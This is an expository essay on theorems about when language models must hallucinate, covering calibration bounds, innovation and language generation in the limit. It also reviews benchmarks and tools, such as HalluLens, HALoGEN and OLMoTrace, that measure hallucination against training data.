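A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" can keep producing new sums without ever making a false statement. OpenAI's paper on hallucination uses such a program to show that not every system must hallucinate. But the same paper proves that pretrained language models must make certain errors, and a later theorem nearly equates hallucination with producing unseen statements. Other researchers have proved that a learner can eventually produce new statements that are all valid. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what a model can infer from its training data and how much of the truth it must cover.

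### Facts that the training data miss

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, imagine a source that produces documents at random, each stating at most one fact. The training data are n independent documents from this source, all of them true. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. Their setup excludes systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which they see no statistical reason for a language model to get wrong.

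The missing mass is the probability that the next fact from the source is not in the training data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate it from the training data alone. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, the number of documents. It works because any of the n documents could equally well have come last. If a document contains a fact that appears nowhere else, that fact would have been new had the document come last. The share of such documents therefore estimates how often the next document will contain a new fact.

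The estimate divides the number of facts that appear once by the total number of mentions, not by the number of distinct facts. Suppose ten documents each state a birthday, eight of them Einstein's and two those of different strangers. Two of the three distinct facts appear once, but the estimate is 2/10 rather than 2/3, because another document would probably be about Einstein again. Ten documents are too few for a reliable estimate, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Collecting more data does not necessarily make the missing mass negligible. In collections where a few items are very common and many are rare, the share of items that appear only once often stays constant as the collection grows.

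### Why calibration leads to errors

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the claims a model generates. Take all the claims to which the model gives one particular probability, and call this group B. The model is calibrated if, in every such group, its probability g(y) for a claim y equals the average probability of the group's claims in the source:

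g(y) = p(B) / |B|,

where p(B) is the total probability the source gives to the group and |B| is the number of claims in it. Miscalibration is half the sum, over all claims, of the differences between the two sides, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

A model can be calibrated without distinguishing the true claims in a group from the false ones. Suppose the source states a stranger's birthday in 365 of every billion documents, but none of these documents are in the training data. A model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of one in a billion. If these dates form a group of their own, their average probability in the source is also one in a billion, so the model is calibrated even though 364 of the dates are wrong. It could avoid these errors by never stating a birthday for her. But a model that did this for every stranger would give unseen facts less probability than the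 source does, and would no longer be calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × |facts| / |possible errors| − 7/√n.

The bound holds for any learning algorithm, but it depends heavily on an assumption about unseen facts. Suppose 20% of a million fact samples occur exactly once, the model is perfectly calibrated, and there are a million possible errors for every fact. The last two terms of the bound are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so at least about 19% of the claims the model generates are false.

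No general lower bound on a calibrated model's rate of false claims could be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that, in this example, repeats a random training fact 80% of the time and picks a random unseen claim the other 20%. With high probability it is close to calibrated, and at most 20% of its claims are false.

The bound applies separately to each kind of fact. Posts about people's lunches may mostly appear once, but the title of a book or article usually appears many times, in catalogues, CVs and other works' references. The bound therefore gives little statistical reason to expect a calibrated model to invent references. Models have still invented them, and some lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting research that cited invented cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which fits the memory limit that Guo and Li later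 proved.

### Generating statements and judging them

OpenAI's paper extends the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of every kind by comparing generation with a yes-or-no test. Half the items in the test are valid statements from the source, and half are errors picked at random. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of possible errors. A language model can take the test by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. The paper proves that

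error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the error rate is how often the model generates an error, and δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the source gives them.

The factor of 2 arises because valid items make up only half of the test. Suppose that 20% of the valid statements about birthdays concern people the training data never mention, and that the model rejects all of these and makes no other mistakes. It then misclassifies 10% of the whole test, and doubling that gives the 20% of valid statements it rejected.

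In the general proof, twice the misclassification rate equals the probability the source gives to rejected statements plus the share of all errors that the model accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors with probability at least equal to their share of E. The model's total probability for rejected statements is within δ of the source's. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors. Adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

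Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave its accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the training loss. Later stages of training have other goals. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" more often than its training text does may have a large δ, and the bound then permits a lower error rate. OpenAI's paper accordingly describes hallucination as inevitable only for pretrained models.

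A further theorem covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and let m be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The theorem guarantees a somewhat lower minimum error rate. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the minimum is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for roughly a billion.

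### From new statements to false ones

These bounds leave open whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, under assumptions taken from Kalai and Vempala, it could do so only if it also stopped producing anything new.

Let O be the set of statements in the training data and U the set of all other possible statements. The innovation rate, g(U), is the probability that the model's output belongs to U. If we count claims rather than strings, this is the hallucination rate under the strict definition. Das and Srivastava instead define the hallucination rate as g(H), the probability that the output belongs to the set H of false statements. Since the training data contain no errors, every false statement is in U, so a model that hallucinates must also innovate.

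The reverse needs two assumptions. One is that at most K statements are true. The other, called Regular Facts, is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, given the training data. Suppose a model gives some probability to an unseen statement y, and let q be the chance that y is true. All |U| unseen statements have this same chance, so the expected number of true ones among them is q × |U|. There are never more than K, so q is at most K/|U|. With probability at least

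1 − K/|U|,

y is therefore false, and the model hallucinates. If there are at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, this probability is 99.9%.

So far, the proof shows only that the model sometimes hallucinates. Suppose its innovation rate is 0.2. Each unseen statement has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, so the part of the 0.2 that goes to true statements is on average at most 0.0002. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches 100 times its average at most 1% of the time. With at least 99% probability, then, true statements receive less than 0.02, and the hallucination rate is at least 0.18. The general form, for a permitted failure probability ε larger than K/|U|, is

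g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(ε|U|)) with probability at least 1 − ε.

Concentrating on a few promising statements would not prevent hallucination. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it puts a lot of probability on one, that one is probably false too. Das and Srivastava use this to prove a much smaller lower bound on the hallucination rate, which holds with greater confidence. In the example, the rate is at least about 0.0002 with probability 99.9%.

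Calibration now matters only as one reason a model might innovate. A calibrated model gives some probability to every fact in the source, so it must innovate if any of those facts are missing from the training data. Adding training data does not weaken the new bound if the innovation rate and the share of true statements stay the same. In Kalai and Vempala's version under Regular Facts alone, an error term grows with the size of the training data and eventually makes the bound useless.

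Under these assumptions, the strict definition and the falsehood definition almost agree. In the example, the hallucination rate is 0.2 under the strict definition and between 0.18 and 0.2 under the falsehood definition.

### The assumption that rules out generalisation

The proof depends on the Regular Facts assumption, which says that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more credible than another. A model generalises by using its training data to tell which unseen statements are true, so the assumption rules out generalisation from the start.

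Arithmetic does not satisfy the Regular Facts assumption. Suppose 1,000 additions are absent from the training data and each has 1,000 possible answers. That makes a million unseen statements, 1,000 of them true, as in the example above. Under Regular Facts, "14159 + 26535 = 40694" and "14159 + 26535 = 40695" would each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. But training data with enough worked sums support a rule that makes the first true and the second false. A model that had learned the rule could have an innovation rate of 0.2 and a hallucination rate of zero, because all its new statements could be correct. This would not contradict the theorem, which would not apply here.

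A relaxed version of the assumption lets an unseen statement be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. This replaces K with rK in the failure probabilities and in the 0.18 bound. If r is 10, the minimum hallucination rate that Das and Srivastava can guarantee with 99% probability falls from 0.18 to about 0.0002. For the sums, r is 1,000, and no guarantee remains.

Kalai and Vempala keep systematic facts out of their set of claims for this reason. They point out that even habits, such as many people eating the same lunch every day, can make r too large for the bound to be useful, and that a model that learns the habits may hallucinate less. Das and Srivastava are less careful when they conclude that "any attempt to generalize beyond the observed support inevitably incurs hallucination". Their claim is true of guessing strangers' birthdays but not of addition. If the statements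 are strings, it also fails for paraphrases, because a rewording of a training sentence is far more likely to be true than a random unseen string.

Their framework also uses an unusual standard of truth, counting a statement as a fact if the source has some chance of producing it and as a hallucination otherwise. A correct sum that the source would never produce is therefore a hallucination. The strict definition gives a similar result, but uses the training data in place of the source. Kalai and Vempala use the same convention as this framework for simplicity, but note that their results do not depend on it.

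Kalai and Vempala end their paper by asking how inventing a book title differs from writing an inequality such as 17 < 124398, if nobody has written either before. People know they can make up true inequalities but not real book titles. Kalai and Vempala think language models might be able to represent the same distinction.

### Tests on invented records and customer reviews

Das and Srivastava tested the link between innovation and hallucination on n-gram models, which choose each word based on the n − 1 words before it. They first repeated an experiment by Miao and Kearns with 10,000 invented records, each giving a person's name, date and place of birth, degree, university, job and employer. They trained the models on a random sample of these records. Every new record the models produced was false, so the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were identical. Das and Srivastava acknowledge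 that this was predictable, since the records contain no pattern from which a model could infer a new one.

Their other experiment used 2,350 customer reviews of up to 20 words and models with n from 2 to 7. An output counted as innovation if it was not among the reviews. To measure hallucination, the researchers read about 900 outputs and judged whether each could be a review. They also put the question to four language models. The hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate according to every judge. This remained true when the researchers did not count outputs that were very close in meaning to a training review.

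This is weak evidence about false statements. The judges decided whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so a coherent complaint about a telephone that never existed would pass and a jumble of real phrases would fail. The design of the experiment also partly explains why the two rates match. An exact copy of a review counts as neither innovation nor, presumably, hallucination. Models that use more of the preceding text have less freedom to depart from the training text, so both rates should fall as n rises. A modern language model could write thousands of new reviews that satisfy the judges, giving it a high innovation rate and a low hallucination rate on this test. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for such models.

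### How a learner can produce only valid new strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a setting in which the training data do distinguish some unseen statements from others. They treat a language as any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. In their game, a learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner must output one not yet shown, and nobody tells it whether its outputs are correct. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the chosen language.

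Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of languages, which is a list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner in this position cannot, in general, work out which language the adversary chose.

Producing valid strings is easier because the learner doesn't have to work out which candidate is the true language. Suppose each candidate is a sequence of whole numbers that increases forever in equal steps, and the adversary shows 7 and 10. The step could be 3 or 1, but 13 and 16 belong to the language either way. With more complicated lists of candidates, there may be no new string that belongs to every remaining candidate, so the learner needs a better strategy.

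A language is consistent if it contains every string shown so far, and critical if it is also contained in every consistent language earlier on the list. At step t, the learner takes the last critical language among the first t and outputs the first string in it that the adversary has not shown. Choosing a smaller language is safer because its strings also belong to every larger language that contains it.

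Suppose the adversary has chosen the even numbers from a list of four sets: all positive whole numbers, the multiples of 3, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, in that order.

| Step | Number shown | Last critical language | Learner's output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Whole numbers | 1 | No |
| 2 | 24 | Multiples of 3 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 36 | Multiples of 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 8 | Multiples of 4 | 4 | Yes |
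| 5 | 2 | Even numbers | 4 | Yes |

At step 4, the learner rules out the multiples of 3 because 8 is not one of them. It then works from the wrong language, the multiples of 4, but its output is valid because every multiple of 4 is even.

The same thing happens in general. Any earlier language that does not contain all of the true one is missing at least one of its strings, and is ruled out once the adversary shows that string. Only finitely many languages come before the true one, so after some step all those that remain contain it, and the true language is critical from then on. Each critical language is a subset of the critical languages before it in the list. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises, the algorithm is then safe because the critical languages that follow the true one are all subsets of it.

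The list of candidates gives the learner a reason to prefer some unseen strings to others, which Regular Facts rules out. The learner makes only finitely many mistakes, but it never finds out that it has made its last one, and the mistakes can continue for an arbitrarily long time if the adversary chooses an unhelpful order for the examples. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives an algorithm that stops making mistakes after a fixed number of distinct examples. That number depends on the language and the list but not on the order. Neither paper shows that ordinary training would lead a neural network to follow such an algorithm.

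### The cost in breadth

At step 4 in the table, the learner could output only multiples of 4, although 2, 6 and 10 were valid too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm may avoid errors by generating from ever smaller parts of the language, and asked whether a learner could produce only valid strings without losing breadth.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a model usually cannot achieve breadth, which they define as eventually being able to produce exactly the unseen strings of the true language. No generator that writes one token at a time can do this if no learner can identify the true language from the list of candidates. Anyone can check which strings such a generator is able to produce, so if it had exactly the right outputs, a learner could compare them with the candidates and identify the language, which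 is impossible. Without the breadth requirement, valid generation is possible for every countable list. If the examples come at random from a fixed source, the chance of failure falls exponentially as their number grows, at a rate that depends on the language and the source.

Their paper uses "hallucination" in two ways. A footnote excludes falsehoods copied from the training data and miscalculations such as "1+1 = 3", and limits the term to plausible falsehoods of unclear origin. In the formal model, however, any string outside the true language can count as a hallucination, whatever its origin.

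Charikar and Pabbaraju found a simple list of languages for which no generator can always avoid false statements without missing true ones. The list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of integers from −i upwards. Suppose the generator has seen the numbers from −5 to 1,000. If the language starts at −5, every number below −5 is false, but if the language is all the integers, a generator that never goes below −5 misses infinitely many true ones.

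The proof turns this dilemma into a strategy for the adversary. At each step, the learner must have a plan for what it would output if the examples stopped. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the plan contains only finitely many numbers below 0, as it must if the learner can succeed when the language starts at 0. The adversary then shows −1 and starts again, until the plan contains only finitely many numbers below −1. By repeating this for ever, it shows every integer, so the true language is the set of all integers. But at infinitely many steps, the learner's plan left out all but finitely many of the negative integers, so the learner fails. The result is strong because the test is lenient. A plan may contain finitely many errors, and the examples and the learner's earlier outputs count towards its coverage.

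This problem does not arise for every list of candidate languages. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. A learner that ignores the examples and outputs 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on will cover every member of the true language and make at most one mistake. It passes Charikar and Pabbaraju's test even though no learner could identify the language from examples.

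The loss of breadth can also be limited. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), Kleinberg and Wei found, for every countable list of languages, an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still outputs at least half of the true language. This share is measured among the first n strings of the language, as n grows. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the learner is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples. The result is compatible with the impossibility results, since a learner that outputs half of an infinite language still leaves out infinitely many strings.

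Kalavasis and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the learner also sees strings from outside the language, labelled as such. It can then achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list. In the integer example, being told that −6 is false rules out every candidate that extends below −5. Kalavasis and colleagues take this result as support for human feedback after pretraining, and Das and Srivastava likewise expect feedback to reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. Feedback is much less informative about arbitrary facts, since a learner that is told a stranger was not born on 3 March still has 364 possible dates.

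### Allowing a fixed rate of hallucination

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner may make only finitely many errors. Panigrahi and colleagues allow errors to continue forever, as long as the long-run share of steps with errors does not exceed a rate β. Even β = 0 permits infinitely many errors. For example, a learner that erred only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make six errors in its first 1,000,000 steps, and its error rate would approach zero.

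They prove that tolerating more errors lets learners handle more collections of languages. Learners can handle some collections at an error rate of zero but not with finitely many errors. For every β above zero, there is also a collection that a learner can handle at rate β but at no lower rate. Tolerating errors does not always increase breadth. For one collection, a learner can eventually produce only valid strings, but only from a vanishing share of the language, and allowing any amount of hallucination does not raise that share above zero.

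All the collections in these results are uncountable, since a learner can handle every countable one with finitely many errors. A collection is countable if each of its languages has a finite description, such as a grammar or a computer program, because we can list the descriptions in order. Most languages in these uncountable collections therefore have no finite description.

Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for some collections of candidates, an adversary can prevent any algorithm from ever producing a correct new string. For example, suppose there are infinitely many people and every possible assignment of birthdays to them is a candidate. Whatever date the learner gives for a person it has not seen, the adversary can choose a different one, so the learner never makes a true new claim. This is the worst-case counterpart of Regular Facts. If the birthdays were random instead of chosen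 by an adversary, about one guess in 365 would be right.

### What the two families of theorems imply together

A model that produces new statements also produces false ones when the training data do not distinguish new truths from new falsehoods, or when the model has to cover all the new truths. The table combines the results for arbitrary facts with those for countable lists of languages.

| What the model has to do | Arbitrary facts | Languages from a countable list |
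|---|---|---|
| Repeat its training data or decline to answer | No false statements | No false statements |
| Produce some new statements | Nearly all of them false | Eventually all valid |
| Cover every new truth | Nearly all its new statements false | Errors unavoidable for many lists, unless the learner also sees labelled false examples |

Calibration belongs in the last row because it requires breadth. A calibrated model has to give some probability to every fact in the source, including those missing from the training data. Pretraining also requires breadth, but later training can relax this requirement. For birthdays, relaxing it means the model stops making guesses that would nearly all have been wrong. For countable lists, it can mean losing some true statements, as when the learner that works from the multiples of 4 leaves out 6 and 10.

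A model's innovation rate therefore does not determine its hallucination rate under the falsehood definition. Suppose that 20% of a model's output is new claims. If they are all guesses at arbitrary facts, almost 20% of the output is false. If three quarters of them are correct sums and the rest are guesses at birthdays, only about 5% of the output is false. Under the strict definition, the hallucination rate would be 20% in both cases.

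## Whether hallucination against training data can be measured

Anyone who has all of a model's training data can search it for the model's claims. Few people outside the company that trained the model can do this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about their training data and computing power. Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

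This secrecy doesn't make the strict or support definition wrong, because a fact can be in a dataset that outsiders never see. A developer could search its own data and publish only the hallucination rate. But outside researchers have to guess what most models were trained on, or study the few models whose data are public.

### Wikipedia as a stand-in

Bang and colleagues built three tasks for HalluLens on the assumptions that nearly all advanced models had been trained on Wikipedia and that no training data describe things that do not exist.

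PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes the questions and reference answers from Wikipedia pages. Half the pages are central in Wikipedia's network and half are more obscure, because Bang and colleagues expect facts from central pages to appear more often in training data. They generate new questions for each evaluation so that developers can't train on them.

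LongWiki has 250 questions that need answers of at least a paragraph. One model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. Bang and colleagues left out web search because checking claims against current web pages is a better test of factuality than of agreement with the training data.

NonExistentRefusal contains questions about invented things. Some have names that combine parts of real species or medicine names, such as "Penapis lusitanica". Others are businesses, events and products that language models made up, such as the Storyhouse bookstore. A model fails if it treats the thing as real.

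The table compares two models from 2024.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions refused | 4% | 57% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not refused | 45% | 27% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 53% | 32% |
| Claims in long answers that Wikipedia supports | 71% | 57% |
| Mixed species and medicine names treated as real | 66% | 11% |
| Invented businesses, events and products treated as real | 19% | 2% |

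Out of 100 short questions, GPT-4o got about 53 right and 43 wrong, while Llama got about 32 right and 12 wrong. Llama's lower hallucination rate came with far fewer correct answers, so it did better only if a wrong answer does more than about two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. The hallucination rates also cover different questions. Llama refused more often on obscure topics, so the questions it did answer were probably easier.

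Later researchers have mostly used HalluLens for other purposes. In 2026, Agnimo and colleagues ran its tasks on three small models from 2023 to study measures of uncertainty. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) applied the tasks to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. It also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the answers instead of the original Llama models, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

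Scores for newer models come from tests that do not use training data as the reference. In HalluHard (2026), which has 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. In HalluWorld, Liu and colleagues define the whole reference world. On its hardest grid-world questions, they report average hallucination rates of 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. These tests are deliberately difficult, so readers cannot tell from their rates whether models have improved since GPT-4o.

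### What the stand-ins measure

PreciseWikiQA counts an answer as a hallucination if it disagrees with the reference answer from Wikipedia or if the judge cannot verify it. But a wrong answer may still have support in the training data. If Wikipedia gives one date for a battle and a popular history website in the training data gives another, a model that repeats the website's date has not hallucinated under Bang and colleagues' any-part rule, but their test counts the answer as a hallucination. To apply the rule, they would have to search the rest of the training data for the wrong date, which they cannot do.

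The test can also penalise an answer that is both true and supported by the model's training data. The questions come from a collection of Wikipedia pages published in 2023. Suppose a page credits a living author with seven novels, the author then publishes another, and a model trained on newer text answers "eight". The judge would mark that answer wrong.

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) define extrinsic hallucination as information that is not grounded in the training data. But they then assume that models have trained on all of Wikipedia and should correctly answer any question it covers, so they count any wrong answer to such a question as a hallucination. In practice, this defines hallucination as falsehood, with Wikipedia as the reference.

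Not every model was trained on Wikipedia, either. Ramesh and colleagues point out that OpenAI left it out of the web text used to train GPT-2. Even for models that were trained on Wikipedia, PreciseWikiQA does not include the cases on which the definitions differ most, such as a correctly guessed birthday that appears nowhere in the training data. Wikipedia contains the answer to every question in the test, so a correct answer is both true and supported.

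LongWiki has a different weakness. It counts a claim against the model if the retrieved Wikipedia passages do not support it, even if the claim is true and the model learned it from a newspaper or a scientific paper. The 29% of GPT-4o's claims that failed the check may include many of this kind.

Invented things are a better test because no reliable text can support a claim that they exist. However, Agnimo and colleagues note that this task measures whether a model fails to abstain, not whether each of its statements is made up. One Claude model described the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, and added that it could not confidently say more. Botanists have named many real plants *brandegeei* after the Brandegees, a couple who collected plants in Mexico, so "native to Mexico" might have been a reasonable inference from the name.

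### An experiment with public training data

Ramesh and colleagues wanted to test models on facts they could not have learned in pretraining. They chose GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, because its pretraining data are public and contain nothing written after 2020. They collected 231 Wikipedia articles on science that editors created after the cutoff, and 124 on artificial intelligence, mostly about newer products such as DeepSeek's chatbot. They fine-tuned GPT-J on these and about 20,000 other articles, and had it write an article for each of the science and AI titles.

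They fine-tuned some versions with differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one example. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single example, A the training procedure and Y any set of possible trained models. Training is differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ Y] + δ.

If ε and δ are small, adding or removing one example barely changes the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and ε = ∞ gives none. The training program provides this privacy by capping each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise to every update. In this experiment, an example was a passage of 512 tokens. A fact that appears in only one passage should be hard to learn, so Ramesh and colleagues included groups of articles that mention the same subjects.

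The accuracy measure was FactScore, which uses a language model to split a text into claims and check each one, here against the original Wikipedia article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed.

| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
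| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Privacy lowered the scores on both sets of articles. The gap between 37.7% and 33.8% is the least certain of these results because it was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the models topic by topic.

The scores before fine-tuning are surprisingly high for a model that had not seen the articles. Some of the AI topics, such as OpenAI and GPT-2, were older than the cutoff. Other claims are easy to infer from a title. A model trained on text about GPT-2 and GPT-3 can reasonably infer that GPT-4.5 is a language model, although GPT-4.5 came out after 2020. If no pretraining text contains that claim, it is a hallucination under the strict definition, but it has indirect grounding.

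Fine-tuning without privacy added less than five percentage points, so most of the claims that passed are not evidence that the model learned anything from the new articles. Many of the failures were complete inventions. For example, the models trained with privacy described AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves algorithms, as a shooter video game.

Ramesh and colleagues also studied VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with differential privacy. It scored 39.5% on the science articles, compared with 50.4% for a similar-sized model trained without privacy. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released before any of the articles existed, scored 39.1%. VaultGemma had probably seen the articles in training, so knowing that a text was in the training data may not reveal much about what a model has learned.

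A smaller experiment removed the uncertainty about what the training data contained. The researchers made up facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and controlled how often each one appeared. Without privacy protection, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. At the strictest privacy settings, it learned none of the made-up facts, even those it saw 900 times in total. A wrong answer about one of these facts would be a failure to learn, since the data contained the right answer.

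### Scoring truth and support separately

FactScore cannot distinguish a false claim from a true one that the article leaves out, but Ramesh and colleagues' human ratings of truth and support can. Computer science students rated claims from 30 of the AI topics and could use a search engine to decide whether a claim was true. For half of those topics, the model without privacy and the model with ε = 16 both had FactScores of at least 50%. The table gives the average ratings for that half.

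| Rating | Without privacy | With ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Support in the source article | 0.54 | 0.32 |

Privacy lowered the truth score by 0.08 and the support score by 0.22, so its effect appeared nearly three times as large when measured by support.

If the scores are read as shares of claims, 43% of the private model's claims were true and only 32% were supported by the article, so at least 11% were true but unsupported. These claims are hallucinations under the support definition but not under the falsehood definition. For the non-private model, the support score was slightly higher than the truth score, which seems odd if the Wikipedia articles are accurate. This may be because students could mark a claim's truth as unclear even if the article supported it.

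However, the students compared each claim with only one article, whereas Ramesh and colleagues' definition covers all the training data. Some of the "unsupported" claims may have come from another Wikipedia article or from GPT-J's pretraining data, so the ratings may overstate how many claims had no support in the training data. The students also counted claims as supported if the article only implied them, which is closer to the support definition than to the strict one.

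Automatic scoring would not easily solve this problem. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 to 0.73 between students who judged support, but only 0.23 to 0.49 between the students and the language model. A larger study that relied on the language model could therefore cover more claims but would measure support less reliably.

### Sorting errors by their source

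In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues first identified false or unsupported output from 14 models, using references such as the official index of Python packages, and then searched pretraining data for the source of some of the errors. They classified an error as Type A if the data contained the correct fact, Type B if the data contained an incorrect or misleading one, and Type C if the data contained neither.

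The researchers had to turn these types into rules that they could apply to millions of documents, and the rules differed between tasks.

| Type | Wrong university for a US senator | Invented meeting between historical figures |
|---|---|---|
| A | The data include a Wikipedia article that gives the correct university | Documents that name each person also give that person's dates of birth and death |
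| B | A document names both the senator and the wrong university, and a sample of ten documents supports the link | Both names occur in one document |
| C | No document names the senator with either the correct or the wrong university | For at least one person, no document gives both the name and the dates |

For the meetings, Type A allows indirect grounding, because the dates alone can rule out a meeting. But Type B requires very little evidence. A document that names both people may be a list of famous Europeans, which does not suggest they met. The rule for senators is stricter, since the documents must support the false claim.

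Most of the models' training data was not public, so Ravichander and colleagues searched substitutes. They used C4, a large collection of web pages, for the Llama models, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Finding a false package name in OpenWebText makes it more likely that GPT-4 saw the name in training. Failing to find it is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 did not see it, because GPT-4 probably trained on far more text, and this makes Type C errors the hardest to establish.

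The definition of Type C also includes an explanation of the error, that the model "over-generalized", which a search of the training data cannot show. If the data contain neither a senator's real university nor the wrong one the model gave, the model may have applied a misleading pattern or guessed.

Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for facts as the models stated them, and that the data might only imply those facts. They suggest that future work should account for facts that can be inferred from the data. Their method also starts from errors, so for questions without a source document it never examines true answers that lack support. It cannot measure how often a model hallucinates under the strict or support definition, though it can help explain why the model was wrong.

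### Matching output to training text

Anyone can search the training data of a few models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a response from an OLMo model with everything the model was trained on. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. For each position in the response, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that appears word for word in the data. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones, keeps those that are longest and contain the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

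In one example, an OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in the training data. In another, the model correctly solved a competition problem, and the tool found one step of the calculation there, that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten.

A match in the training data does not show that the data support the claim. If a model outputs "the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", those words would match part of the sentence "It is a myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon". Liu, Blanton and colleagues therefore warn users not to treat matching documents as evidence for the output or as its cause.

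The absence of a match is also inconclusive. The tool misses paraphrases and cannot combine facts from separate documents, such as Edith Marsh's date of birth and her authorship of *The Glass Orchard*. The weekday of her birth is even harder to trace, because the evidence is a pattern across thousands of newspapers. The tool might find the step with 210, but this would not explain how the model selected the steps or their order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that word-for-word matching works well for memorised facts but poorly for output that combines several sources.

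Even small changes in wording can make a source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The new names broke long matches into short fragments that many programs shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. The renamed code still did the same job as the original, just as a paraphrase makes the same claim.

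*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool to study moral judgments by an OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. The 1% figure is weak evidence that the decisions were new, because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it. It therefore has fewer tokens to match, and the tool favours long passages.

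To measure indirect grounding, a tool would have to search for the facts and examples that a claim follows from, and then check the inference. LongWiki does a little of this by having a language model read several passages and judge whether they support a claim. But LongWiki searches only Wikipedia, and a model that checks inferences can make mistakes.

### What counts as training data

Even with a complete archive, researchers have to decide which text to count. The data for OLMo's largest model include 4,575 billion tokens from pretraining, 34 billion from a middle stage and 1.6 billion from later training. The step with 210 matched a text from the later training, so it counts as new only if researchers exclude that stage.

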